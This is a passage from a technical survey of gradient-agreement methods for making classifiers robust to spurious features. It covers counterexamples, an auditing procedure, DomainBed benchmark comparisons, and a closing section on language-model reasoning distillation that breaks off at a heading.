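GroupDRO would instead favour the group with the highest loss. The difference matters if one group has random labels. That group's loss stays high no matter how long training continues, so GroupDRO keeps raising its weight. In the running example, however, the group's average gradient is zero at the start and later opposes the other groups' gradients.

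The rule uses the same signal as the alignment methods and has the same weakness. In the running example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the inner products with the sum are 1.62 for A and 1.34 for B at zero weights. The rule therefore gives more weight to A, where colour is more reliable, and this strengthens the spurious feature. With the two groups from environment inference, both values are 0.50 and the weights stay equal, which is enough to remove colour. The choice of groups matters more here than the weighting.

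### An auditing procedure

These parts fit together into a procedure for checking a model during or after training. Each step below comes with the evidence for it.

1. Choose the environments. Use the recorded ones, and run XRM as well, because the recorded ones may differ too little to expose the problem, as in Colored MNIST. Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM's environments on seven datasets of this type and on five from DomainBed. The methods in their main tests were reweighting methods and one that aligns feature statistics across environments. None of them compares gradients, so the combination with a gradient test is unproven.

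2. Compare the environment gradients at several saved checkpoints, and compare two batches from the same environment to measure the noise. The need for both follows from the algebra of averaged gradients. There is no validated threshold for how much disagreement should cause concern.

3. Look at the examples behind the disagreement, such as those in XRM's smaller environment or those with the longest gradients, and write down what they have in common. On datasets with a planted spurious feature, such as Waterbirds, researchers can check that the right examples come up. The CIFAR-10 backgrounds are an encouraging case without a planted feature, but wrong labels and rare animals would appear in the same list.

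4. Shuffle or replace each candidate feature within every environment and recompute the gradients. If the disagreement shrinks well below its original level, the feature is a likely cause. Parascandolo's experiment supports the general idea at random initialisation, for a feature known in advance. Its use on trained networks rests on the arithmetic above.

5. Change the suspected feature in individual inputs and see whether the prediction changes. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, build pairs that share everything relevant to the label and differ in one attribute, such as the same digit in two colours or a portrait edited to change the person's gender. The share of pairs with two different predictions directly measures the model's reliance on that attribute, and it doesn't depend on any theory about gradients.

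The last step can still miss a weaker dependence. In the running example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the pooled model's prediction changes within every pair that differs in colour. With correlations of 0.8 and −0.4, pooled training ends at weights of (0.48, 0.15), and changing the colour moves the score by 0.30 but never changes the prediction. An auditor should therefore compare the scores within each pair as well as the predicted classes.

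## When agreement fails to separate invariant from spurious features

An auditor who only compares gradients has to infer that a feature is invariant if its gradients agree and spurious if they disagree. Each inference needs its own evidence, because either can fail without the other. A test might pass many spurious features and never reject an invariant one, or do the reverse.

### Spurious features that pass

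Suppose colour in the running example matches the label in 85% of images in both A and B. The two environments then have the same distribution, so their losses, gradients, gradient variances and Hessians are equal at every setting of the weights. The correlation between colour and label may still reverse in a third environment, but no calculation on the training data can reveal that.

Spurious features can also pass the agreement test when each one's correlation with the label varies between environments, if the changes cancel. For example, the paper behind each digit could also be coloured, with a colour that is independent of shape and ink colour given the label. Ink colour matches the label in 90% of images in A and 80% in B, while paper colour matches it in 80% in A and 90% in B. The number of colours that match the label then has the same distribution in both environments. If a network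 adds the two colours together and passes the sum to its classifier along with shape, the classifier receives data with the same distribution from A and B.

The best weights for that classifier are 0.20 for shape and 0.43 for each colour, and its training accuracy is 91.5%. If both colours matched only 10% of the time, accuracy would be 14.5%. (These figures are again calculated from the example's settings.)

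Comparing gradients before the network adds the colours only partly helps. With the same predictor, the gradient on the ink weight is −0.09 in A and +0.09 in B. But IGA's penalty on the three separate weights is zero at $(2, w, w)$ for every $w$, so it does not force the colour weights to zero. With a very large $\lambda$ and $\alpha=1$, IGA ends with weights of 0.71 for shape and 0.15 for each colour, so the model follows shape but still uses colour.

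### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved how many environments are needed to rule out such combinations in a linear model. In their setting, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The invariant features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c$, and the $d_s$ spurious features are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The model receives a linear mixture of all the features.

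The proof looks for a direction $p$ among the spurious features such that

$$p\cdot\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\,\tilde\mu\quad\text{for every training environment } e,$$

with the same number $\tilde\mu$ throughout. The best weight for a Gaussian feature is twice its mean divided by its variance, so the best weight for the combined feature is $2\tilde\mu$ in every environment. The combination therefore meets IRM's condition exactly, although each feature in it is spurious.

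With $E$ environments, $p$ must satisfy $E$ equations. If $E\le d_s$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, a solution exists, and a predictor that uses it has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor. If $E>d_s$, any non-constant predictor that meets IRM's condition must ignore the spurious features, except in degenerate cases. Three training environments are therefore enough for at most two spurious dimensions, and Rosenfeld and his colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious dimensions than environments.

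The theorem is about IRM, but much of it also applies to gradient agreement. At the bad solution, the classifier's gradient is zero in every environment, so the gradients agree trivially. If the variances $\sigma_e^2$ are also equal, the classifier's inputs have the same relation to the label in every environment, so matching the classifier's losses, gradient variances or Hessians across environments cannot help either.

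The same count applies to IGA's penalty on all the weights, at least with squared error and equal variances. Write $w_c$ and $w_s$ for the weights on the invariant and spurious features. The environment gradients are then equal exactly when

$$\mu_c\cdot w_c+\mu_e\cdot w_s=1\quad\text{for every } e,$$

and unless the means are in a special position, this forces $w_s$ to zero only if $E>d_s$.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that no realistic number of training environments can rule out. It ignores the spurious features inside a ball around each training environment's mean and uses them everywhere else. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and a ball radius about 1.2 times the typical distance from the mean, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside the balls, so the IRM penalty is tiny. In this theorem, the penalty is the average squared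 length of the classifier's environment gradients. The variance of those gradients between environments can't exceed this average, so a test that compares the gradients would accept the predictor too. In a sufficiently different environment with reversed correlations, the predictor would be wrong almost every time. The construction proves that such a predictor exists, but there is no evidence that training tends to find one.

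### Counterexamples to invariant risk minimisation

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, by Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, describes a two-bit problem where IRM does worse than pooled training. Shape matches the label in 90% of images, and colour matches it in 80% in one training environment and 75% in the other. With a very large penalty, IRM learns weights of 0.63 for shape and 0.33 for colour. When colour matches the label in only 10% of images, IRM's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.30 for pooled training and 0.18 for the best shape-only predictor. (The paper prints 0.28 for pooled training, but its own weights give 0.30.) All three models predict the label that shape indicates, so they have the same accuracy despite their different losses.

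The cause is the slope that IRM penalises. If shape has correlation $a$ with the label and colour has correlation $c_e$, the slope is

$$w_1^2+w_2^2-a\,w_1+c_e\,w_2\,(2a\,w_1-1).$$

When $w_1=1/(2a)$, the last term is zero for any colour correlation. If $a$ is above about 0.71, some nonzero colour weight makes the rest zero too. In this problem $a$ is 0.8, so with these weights the penalty is zero in every possible environment, and adding any number of environments where colour matches more than 72% of the time doesn't change which predictor IRM selects.

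This failure is specific to IRM. At the bad solution, the environment gradients are (−0.016, +0.031) and (−0.043, +0.081), so a training step in either environment would raise the shape weight and lower the colour weight. IGA's penalty is zero only at (1.25, 0), where colour has no weight. However, the two gradients are exactly parallel, which gives them a cosine of 1, so a researcher who took that as proof of invariance would accept the bad predictor. Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) report in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* that IRM's penalty is also unstable under small changes to the best regressor.

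Another counterexample has two invariant features. Used alone, each has a best weight of 0.3 in every environment, but the share of examples in which the second feature is zero varies between environments. The loss is 0.47 in every environment with the first feature alone and $0.47+0.09\,\theta$ with the second alone, where $\theta$ is a parameter of the environment between −1/6 and 1/3. If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, IRM chooses the second feature, even though its loss approaches 0.50 in environments where $\theta$ is close to 1/3.

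A linear model trained by comparing gradients can use both features instead of choosing one. Its gradient is zero in every environment when both weights are 0.3, and its loss at those weights, $0.44+0.09\,\theta$, stays below 0.47. But gradient methods still share the general limitation that when several predictors are invariant, agreement across training environments does not determine which will do best in other environments.

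### Invariant features that fail

False alarms can arise in a simpler setting. Suppose that 25% of labels are flipped in environment A and 15% in B, perhaps because one hospital keeps more careful records. Shape then has a correlation of 0.5 with the label in A and 0.7 in B. Suppose also that colour matches the label in 80% of images in both environments, but that this relationship reverses at test time. At zero weights, each feature's gradient is minus its correlation with the label, so the gradients for shape differ between environments while those for colour agree.

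| | Shape (invariant) | Colour (spurious) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient in A | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gradient in B | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Sign agreement | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-to-deviation ratio | 6 | infinite |
| Contribution to between-environment variance | 0.01 | 0 |

A sign test passes both features, and measures that depend on gradient size rank colour, the spurious feature, above shape, the invariant one. With a threshold of 16 on the mean-to-deviation ratio, training permanently blocks shape and ends with weights (0, 0.6), so the model uses only colour. IGA with a very large $\lambda$ and $\alpha=1$ ends at the same weights. Pooled training gives both features a weight of 0.44, so trying to remove the spurious feature does more harm here than leaving it in.

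In this example, the relation between shape and the correct label is the same in every environment, and a user of the model wants it to learn that relation. Shape fails the definition of invariance only for the recorded labels, because their probability given shape differs between environments.

Differences in scale cause false alarms even when the definition holds exactly. In the regression problem of Arjovsky and colleagues, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, let $v$ be the variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ (10 in one environment, 20 in the other). At zero weights, the gradient for the cause is −10 and −20, although its effect on $Y$ is identical. For general weights, the gradient is

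$$\big(v\,(w_1+w_2-1),\;\; v\,(w_1+2w_2-2)+w_2\big).$$

The gradients of the two environments are equal only at $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$, where the model uses only the effect and not the cause, so IGA's penalty pushes the model towards the wrong variable.

A model that is too simple has the same problem. According to *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), invariance tests that assume a linear model typically reject every set of variables when the true relation is sufficiently nonlinear. If $Y=X^2$, for example, the best straight line has a slope of 1 when $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a slope of 3 when it is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The gradients disagree because a straight line can't fit the curve, even though the relation between $X$ and $Y$ is the same in both environments.

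Class balance can even reverse a gradient's sign. If shape is coded as 1 or 0 instead of +1 or −1 and matches the label 75% of the time, its gradient at zero weights is −0.25 when the classes are equally common and +0.05 when only 20% of the labels are +1. With one environment of each kind, the AND-mask would block shape at the first step.

Gradient agreement also depends on the stage of training. Suppose a feature always has the same sign as the label but a magnitude of 3 in A and 1 in B, and the model uses a logistic loss. At the start, the gradient in A is three times as large as in B. By the time the weight reaches 2, the model has fitted A almost perfectly, and A's gradient is one sixteenth of B's. At some point in between, the two gradients are equal.

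### Noisy images

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, studied noise in the inputs, such as snow that partly covers a dog. They argue that noise breaks most penalties because it changes the loss and its gradients even for the ideal predictor. Their method, ICorr, instead compares

$$\rho_e=\mathbb E_e\big[(f(x)-\mathbb E_e f(x))\,y\big]$$

across environments, where $f(x)$ is the model's score. They call this a correlation, though strictly it is a covariance. For a linear model, noise that is independent of the label has no effect on it.

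Jin and colleagues' general argument is sound, but their two-bit case study overstates the damage. In the case study, noise of different strengths affects shape and colour in the two training environments. They calculate that IGA with an unlimited penalty sets both weights to zero. But their own formula gives unequal environment gradients at zero weights, (−0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, −0.5). The formula is zero at weights of 1.04 for shape and −0.21 for colour, and a model with those weights predicts according to shape.

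The image experiments are stronger evidence. Jin's group trained networks on Colored MNIST, keeping the first environment clean and adding Gaussian noise of variance 0, 0.5 or 1 to the second. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs on clean test images with reversed colour.

| | No noise | Variance 0.5 | Variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 27.1% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| IRM | 67.5% | 36.9% | 31.2% |
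| V-REx | 69.0% | 43.2% | 33.0% |
| Fishr | 69.1% | 37.0% | 27.0% |
| ICorr | 68.3% | 53.7% | 44.2% |

Noise in one environment removes almost all of Fishr's advantage over pooled training. The settings came from earlier work on clean images, which may have exaggerated the drop. ICorr performed better, but at the highest noise level its average accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, and single runs ranged from 18% to 68%. On noisy versions of PACS and VLCS, ICorr's average accuracy across the four test sources was about two percentage points higher than that of both pooled training and Fishr. The researchers chose those models using data from the test environment.

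ICorr does not solve the problem of unequal label noise. In the example with gradients of −0.5 and −0.7, $\rho_e$ is $0.5w_1+0.6w_2$ in A and $0.7w_1+0.6w_2$ in B. The two values are equal only if the shape weight $w_1$ is zero, so ICorr would discard shape too.

### Entangled features

Even without noise, a spurious feature can make the gradients of an invariant one disagree. In the original running example, the difference between A's and B's gradients on the shape weight is

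$$0.5\,(c_A-c_B)\,w_2 .$$

The disagreement between environments on the shape weight's gradient is proportional to the colour weight and does not depend on how well shape predicts the label. Once the model relies on colour, correcting the errors colour causes requires a different adjustment to the shape weight in each environment. Disagreement on one weight may therefore be evidence about another, which is why the shuffling test is more informative than reading the gradients one by one.

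When shape and colour share a weight, like the output weight in the network with one hidden unit, a sign test can let both through or block both, and in either case it fails to separate them. For example, suppose a single weight $u$ multiplies the sum of shape and colour, with colour correlations of 0.8 in A and −0.7 in B. The gradients at $u = 0$ are −1.3 in A and +0.2 in B. Because their signs differ, the test blocks $u$, and the model can no longer learn shape through it.

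### The linear unit tests

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) presents small problems that isolate several of these difficulties. Koyama and Yamaguchi used some of these problems in their linear tests of IGA. Each problem has five invariant and five spurious inputs and, by default, three training environments with 10,000 examples each. At test time the spurious inputs are shuffled among the examples, so only a model that ignores them can do well.

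Example 1 is regression from causes and effects, with noise that differs between environments. Example 2 imitates the problem of classifying cows and camels. Across its three environments, the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples. The invariant inputs are multiplied by 0.01. Example 3 is a linear version of the spirals problem. The gap between the classes is narrow along the invariant inputs and wide along the spurious ones, where its direction differs in each environment. In the scrambled version of each problem, a random rotation mixes all the inputs.

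The next table shows the published test errors, averaged over the three environments. Example 1 uses mean squared error, and the others use the share of wrong answers. The oracle is a model trained with the spurious inputs shuffled.

| | AND-mask | Pooled training | IGA | IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| Example 1, scrambled | 11.2 | 13.3 | 17.7 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
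| Example 2 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Example 2, scrambled | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Example 3 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Example 3, scrambled | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 |

IGA does worse than pooled training on Example 1, as the calculation with causes and effects predicts. The AND-mask comes close to the oracle there, but probably because one environment has very little noise. In a version with one cause, one effect and the same noise levels (variances of 0.1, 1.5 and 2), the gradient for the effect's weight changes sign early in the low-noise environment, and the mask freezes that weight. Dead zones like this usually hinder learning, but here the dead zone keeps the effect's weight small. Training ends with weights of about 0.84 on the cause and 0.16 on the effect, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 for pooled training.

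Every method failed on Example 2. A classifier that used only the background would get 43%, 50% and 42% of the shuffled examples wrong in the three environments, and IRM's and IGA's errors match these rates almost exactly. On Example 3 the AND-mask had some success, but its error varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and scrambling removed most of the gain.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the invariance methods. Aubin and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on validation data that still contained the spurious correlations, which favours models that use those correlations. But anyone without access to a new environment faces the same difficulty.

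### Replies to these objections

Collecting more varied environments can help. On Example 3, the AND-mask and IRM approached the oracle at about six environments, one more than the number of spurious inputs, which matches the count in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem. But the AND-mask still failed when the inputs were scrambled, and IGA improved with extra environments only on the unscrambled Example 2. Environments chosen to differ in their spurious features are also likely to differ in label noise, class balance and scale, and those differences cause false alarms.

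The right normalisation removes some false alarms. Giving the two classes equal weight within each environment fixes the class-balance example. For a single feature and squared error, dividing the gradient by the feature's mean square gives the current weight minus the environment's best weight. In the regression problem with the cause as the only feature, this turns gradients of −10 and −20 into −1 in both environments.

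Other normalisations don't help. Dividing the cause by its own standard deviation in each environment would change its true coefficient from 1 in both to 3.2 and 4.5, which creates a disagreement between them. With unequal label noise, scaling each environment's gradient to length 1 changes the shape entries to −0.64 and −0.76 and the colour entries to −0.77 and −0.65. The gaps are now about equal, so colour no longer looks more consistent than shape, but the comparison still can't separate the two.

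Gradient agreement is best treated as evidence that a feature is invariant, not proof. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of the features a model uses are spurious, and that a test passes 90% of the invariant features and 50% of the spurious ones. A feature that passes then has a 12% chance of being spurious, and one that fails has a 56% chance. Such a test is useful for deciding which features to inspect first, but removing every feature that failed would discard almost as many invariant features as spurious ones. Nobody has measured these rates for a real network.

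### When the inference holds

Agreement is good evidence of invariance if the training environments vary every spurious feature the model could use, including combinations of them. In the linear setting, this requires more environments than spurious dimensions. The gradients must also be equal, to within an error smaller than the differences a spurious feature would cause. Matching only in sign or direction is not enough. The comparison must include all the weights through which spurious features could act, since comparing only the classifier's gradients misses features that earlier layers have combined.

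The new environment must also be related to the old ones in a regular way. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuous family of environments in which a predictor is invariant across infinitely many training environments but not in the rest. In an analytic family, by contrast, the data probabilities over any small range of environments determine the probabilities everywhere else. They prove that if the inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two environments from such a family are enough to identify the predictors that meet IRM's original condition. For IRM's simpler gradient condition, their proof requires a continuous range of training environments. The running example is a favourable case because equal gradients in A and B guarantee the same gradient in the test environment.

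Gradient disagreement is good evidence of a spurious feature if the model is flexible enough to express the invariant relation, and if label noise, class balance and feature scale are the same across environments or the researcher has corrected for any differences. To attribute the disagreement to a particular feature, the researcher also needs weights that serve only that feature and a model that doesn't already rely on another spurious feature. A shuffling test can replace both of these additional requirements.

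Colored MNIST nearly meets these conditions because it has equal label noise in every environment and a single spurious feature. With scans from several hospitals, a researcher can count the classes and estimate label noise by having specialists relabel a sample, but has no comparable way to count the spurious features.

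## Results on benchmarks and in language-model fine-tuning

Researchers can't count the spurious features in a set of photographs, so they usually judge training methods by their accuracy in an environment left out of training. On real images, methods based on gradient agreement are at most a few percentage points more accurate than pooled training, and some are less accurate. Their ranking also depends on how the training settings were chosen.

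### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed in 2020 to compare such methods on equal terms. Two of its seven datasets, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, consist of handwritten digits. The environments in Rotated MNIST differ in the angle of the digits. The other five datasets are VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. DomainNet has 586,575 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, including photographs and quick drawings.

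The researchers test on each environment in turn and score a method by its average accuracy. On the five real datasets, every method starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers try 20 random choices of hyperparameters for each method. These are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate or the penalty weight $\lambda$. All methods train for the same number of steps, and the researchers run the whole search three times. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method did significantly better than pooled training under these conditions. Shahtalebi and colleagues give this as a reason for developing new methods, as do Ramé and colleagues.

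WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in the same year, collects datasets whose environments arise in practice, such as tissue slides from several hospitals or product reviews by different customers. Most of these datasets also have validation environments that appear in neither the training set nor the test set. Shi and colleagues reported larger gains for Fish on some WILDS datasets than on DomainBed, but Fish did worse than pooled training on iWildCam, a set of photos from hundreds of wildlife cameras.

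### The rule for choosing hyperparameters

Shahtalebi and colleagues describe the three rules DomainBed offers for picking one of the 20 settings after the search. The training-domain rule holds back 20% of the data from each training environment and picks the model that is most accurate on that data. The leave-one-out rule trains without one of the training environments, measures accuracy on it, repeats this for each training environment, and averages the results. The test-domain rule uses labelled data from the test environment, but it considers only the final weights of each run, which prevents using test data to decide when to stop training.

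In the running example, the training-domain rule selects the kind of model that an alignment method is meant to avoid. With colour correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, a model that follows colour is 85% accurate on the held-back data, and a model that follows shape is 75% accurate. IGA switches from colour to shape at a $\lambda$ of about 10, so the rule would exclude every $\lambda$ large enough to make the model follow shape. The leave-one-out rule can't help either, because removing one of the two training environments leaves only one, and the variance penalty is then zero at every setting of the weights.

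Ramé and colleagues prefer the test-domain rule for this reason. They add that models with equal accuracy on the training environments can behave very differently in other environments, so the training-domain rule provides little basis for choosing among them. They also argue that a user would normally label some examples from a new environment before relying on a model there.

One weakness of the last argument is that a user with labelled examples from the new environment could also train on them. In the running example, the test environment has a colour correlation of −0.8, and adding it to the training set with equal weight lowers the average colour correlation to 0.2. Pooled training then produces weights of (0.48, 0.15) and is 75% accurate in the test environment, the same as the shape-only predictor. A fair comparison under the test-domain rule would include training on the labelled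 examples. With only a handful of them, though, using them to choose among 20 models may be more reliable than training on them.

### Scores under one protocol

The table gives the accuracies that *Fishr* reports under the training-domain rule, with standard errors over the three repeats. It includes CORAL for reference, which matches the covariance of a network's features across environments instead of comparing gradients. Ramé and colleagues ran IGA, with its penalty applied to all the weights, on only two of the datasets and gave no standard errors for its averages.

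| | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 46.1 ± 1.8 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 66.6 |
| AND-mask | 51.3 ± 0.2 | 97.6 ± 0.1 | 78.1 ± 0.9 | 84.4 ± 0.9 | 65.6 ± 0.4 | 44.6 ± 0.3 | 37.2 ± 0.6 | 65.5 |
| SAND-mask | 51.8 ± 0.2 | 97.4 ± 0.1 | 77.4 ± 0.2 | 84.6 ± 0.9 | 65.8 ± 0.4 | 42.9 ± 1.7 | 32.1 ± 0.6 | 64.6 |
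| IGA | 51.6 | – | – | – | 57.1 | – | – | – |
| Fish | 51.6 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.3 | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 45.1 ± 1.3 | 42.7 ± 0.2 | 67.1 |
| Fishr | 52.0 ± 0.2 | 97.8 ± 0.0 | 77.8 ± 0.1 | 85.5 ± 0.4 | 67.8 ± 0.1 | 47.4 ± 1.6 | 41.7 ± 0.0 | 67.1 |
| CORAL | 51.5 ± 0.1 | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 47.6 ± 1.0 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 67.5 |

Fish and Fishr each beat pooled training by 0.5 points on average, which is only about one and a half standard errors if the errors are independent. Their gains are clearer on Office-Home (2.1 points for Fish and 1.3 for Fishr) and DomainNet (1.8 for Fish and 0.8 for Fishr). But CORAL has a higher average than either, so a method can get gains of this size without comparing gradients.

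The methods' scores differ little on Colored MNIST. Each score is an average over three test environments, in which pooled training gets 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%. In the third environment, where the colour is reversed, every gradient method also stays near 10% under this rule, as expected from the running example. ARM, which adapts to the test environment while making predictions there, has the best score on this dataset, 56.2%.

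Both masks do worse than pooled training, mainly because of DomainNet, where the AND-mask loses 3.7 points and the SAND-mask 8.8. DomainNet has five training environments, and requiring all five to agree on a gradient's sign blocks 94% of the possible sign patterns, compared with 75% for three environments. Every method trains for the same number of steps, so slow learning in dead zones is a plausible cause, though these scores can't confirm it. The AND-mask's success on the spirals dataset has not carried over to real images.

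### What changes with test data

The test-domain rule gives a different ranking. The next table shows averages over the five real datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| | Colored MNIST, test-domain rule | All seven, test-domain rule | Five real, test-domain rule | Five real, training-domain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 68.7 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 ± 0.4 | 67.5 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
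| SAND-mask | 62.3 ± 1.0 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 |
| Fish | 61.8 ± 0.8 | 69.1 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| Fishr | 68.8 ± 1.4 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 64.0 |
| CORAL | 58.6 ± 0.5 | 69.2 | 65.6 | 64.6 |

Fishr now leads pooled training by 2.1 points across all seven datasets, but three quarters of that lead comes from Colored MNIST. On the five real datasets the lead is 0.7 points, and CORAL scores almost the same as Fishr. Fish does slightly better than pooled training on these datasets under the training-domain rule and slightly worse under the test-domain rule. Part of this reversal comes from Office-Home, where Fish gets 68.6% under the training-domain rule and 66.0%, with a standard error of 2.9 points, under the test-domain rule.

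A penalty with an adjustable weight has an advantage when labeled data from the test environment are used to choose that weight. Ramé and colleagues point out that this selection method would choose a small $\lambda$ if environment-specific correlations help at test time, which makes Fishr behave like pooled training, and a large $\lambda$ if they hurt. This is useful to someone who has those labels, but part of any improvement is then due to the labels.

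In Shahtalebi and colleagues' own results under the test-domain rule, the SAND-mask gets 62.3% accuracy on Colored MNIST. That is 3.7 points above the AND-mask but well below IRM (67.7%) and V-REx (67.0%), so these results don't support their claim that the SAND-mask significantly improves the best accuracy on this dataset.

Among the real datasets, TerraIncognita has the spurious feature that is easiest to guess, since each camera has a fixed background. Under the test-domain rule, pooled training gets 53.0% there, Fish 50.8%, the SAND-mask 50.2% and the AND-mask 49.8%. The standard errors are at most 0.4, so the gaps between pooled training and the other three methods are larger than the noise. Fish also does poorly on iWildCam. Unequal class balance may be the cause, because different cameras photograph different mixtures of species.

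Fishr gets 53.6% on TerraIncognita, and Ramé and colleagues stress that it is the only method to beat pooled training on all five real datasets. This result depends on the range of $\lambda$ they searched. When they raised the upper limit from 10,000 to 100,000, the average over all datasets hardly changed, but accuracy on TerraIncognita fell to 52.2%, below pooled training.

### A 2025 comparison

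In 2025, Do and colleagues published higher DomainBed scores for their method, POGM, which looks for an update that suits the least favoured environment. Under the test-domain rule, POGM averages 71.7%, compared with 70.8% for Fishr and 68.7% for pooled training. Among the real datasets, its largest gain over pooled training is on VLCS, from 77.6% to 82.0%. On Colored MNIST, it scores 66.3%, 8.5 points above pooled training but below Fishr.

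The comparison is weaker than a fresh evaluation would be because Do and colleagues evidently copied the scores for pooled training, both masks, Fish and Fishr from *Fishr*. The scores are identical, including the standard errors. Copying them avoided a lot of computation, since running one method with 20 settings, three repeats and 22 test environments across the five real datasets takes 1,320 training runs. But it also led to a mistake. Their scores for a method called SAGM on five datasets are the ones *Fishr* gives for a different method, CDANN.

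POGM's lead is also smaller in their other experiments, which varied three of its settings in turn. Under the test-domain rule, no version averaged more than 70.7%, a point below the main result. On DomainNet, the best of these versions reached 40.2%, below both the main result (42.6%) and pooled training (41.3%). Under the training-domain rule, the best average was 66.9%, only 0.3 points above pooled training.

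These scores come from a ResNet-50, which is small by current standards. They are weak evidence about large pretrained models, whose features may already depend less on image style. According to Do and colleagues, their implementation may run out of memory on very large models.

### Do the gains come from agreement across environments?

A method that compares environments also changes training in other ways. Fish, for example, smooths the path of the weights by moving them only part of the way towards those of its trained copy. To separate the effect of smoothing from that of comparing environments, Shi and colleagues ran Fish on groups of examples formed at random. Random groups have the same underlying distribution, so the inner product of their gradients is, on average, the squared length of the pooled gradient, which contains no information about differences between environments.

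On VLCS, Fish scored 77.7% with random groups and 77.6% with real environments, so using the real ones added nothing. But Fish barely improved on pooled training, which reached 77.5%. This comparison can be informative only on datasets where Fish clearly helps, such as Office-Home or DomainNet. Mansilla and colleagues ran a similar test of sign masks on PACS, where real environments mostly did better.

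POGM achieves more than half of its gains on VLCS and Office-Home when it hardly uses gradient agreement. Its setting $\kappa$ limits how far the update can move from a plain average of the models trained on each environment. At a $\kappa$ of 0.05, the search for agreement can change the update by only 5% of its length. Do and colleagues report 80.4% on VLCS at this setting, a gain of 2.8 points out of POGM's full 4.4, and 68.3% on Office-Home, a gain of 1.9 out of 3.6. These gains may come from training separate copies and averaging them, or from differences between Do and colleagues' code and the code behind the copied baseline. Running their code with $\kappa$ at zero would distinguish these explanations.

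Adding SWAD to POGM raises accuracy on PACS from 88.4% to 91.2%, a larger gain than the 1.7 points POGM itself adds over pooled training. SWAD averages a model's weights over many training steps and does not compare environments.

Better accuracy on these datasets also doesn't necessarily mean that a network relies less on spurious features. Ramé and colleagues use a distinction from Ye and colleagues (2021) between correlation shifts, in which a feature's relation to the label changes, and diversity shifts, in which the images come from related but distinct sources, such as photographs and drawings. Colored MNIST has a correlation shift, but the real datasets mostly have diversity shifts. A network that didn't rely on spurious features to begin with can still improve on drawings by learning features that work for both photographs and drawings.

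### Computing costs

Fishr, when applied to the final layer, adds only a few per cent to training time and raises memory use by 7.0% on DomainNet and 0.2% on PACS. Ramé and colleagues estimate that, with $E$ training environments, Fish takes $E$ times as long as pooled training and IGA takes about $E+1$ times as long. On PACS, which has three training environments, Fish would take three times as long and IGA about four times.

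The estimate for Fish may be too high for some hardware. A pooled step in DomainBed also uses one batch from each environment, so both methods do about the same amount of arithmetic. But Fish has to process the batches one after another, which slows it most when a single batch leaves much of the processor idle. IGA's extra computation is harder to avoid because its penalty requires second derivatives.

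### Matched problems for a language model

Choi and Kim, like Ding, Xiong and Yang, compared language-model gradients from different tasks, which can conflict without any spurious feature.

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the original idea. Its environments are four subject areas: mathematics, medicine, law and science. The same arithmetic might appear in one problem about dollar amounts and in another about drug doses. A model that has learned the logic should be able to solve both, so the researchers treat gradient disagreement between matched problems as a sign that the model relies on the wording of one subject. (Their method shares the abbreviation IGA with Koyama and Yamaguchi's variance penalty, but it is a gradient mask.)

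The researchers built the problems by giving 50,000 reasoning problems to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. For each one, GPT-4.5 extracted a graph of the logical steps, then wrote a problem with the same graph in each subject area, along with a worked solution. It also rated how well the structures matched, and the researchers discarded poor matches, which left 39,000 sets of four. They used 80% of the sets to fine-tune LLaMA-2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023.

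Matching helps prevent some of the false alarms described earlier, because the environments no longer differ in difficulty or in the mix of problem types. But it can't reveal a shortcut that all four versions share. If GPT-4.5 tends to phrase the final step of a solution in a certain way, it will probably do so in every subject, and the gradients for that habit will agree.

### Where the 14 points come from

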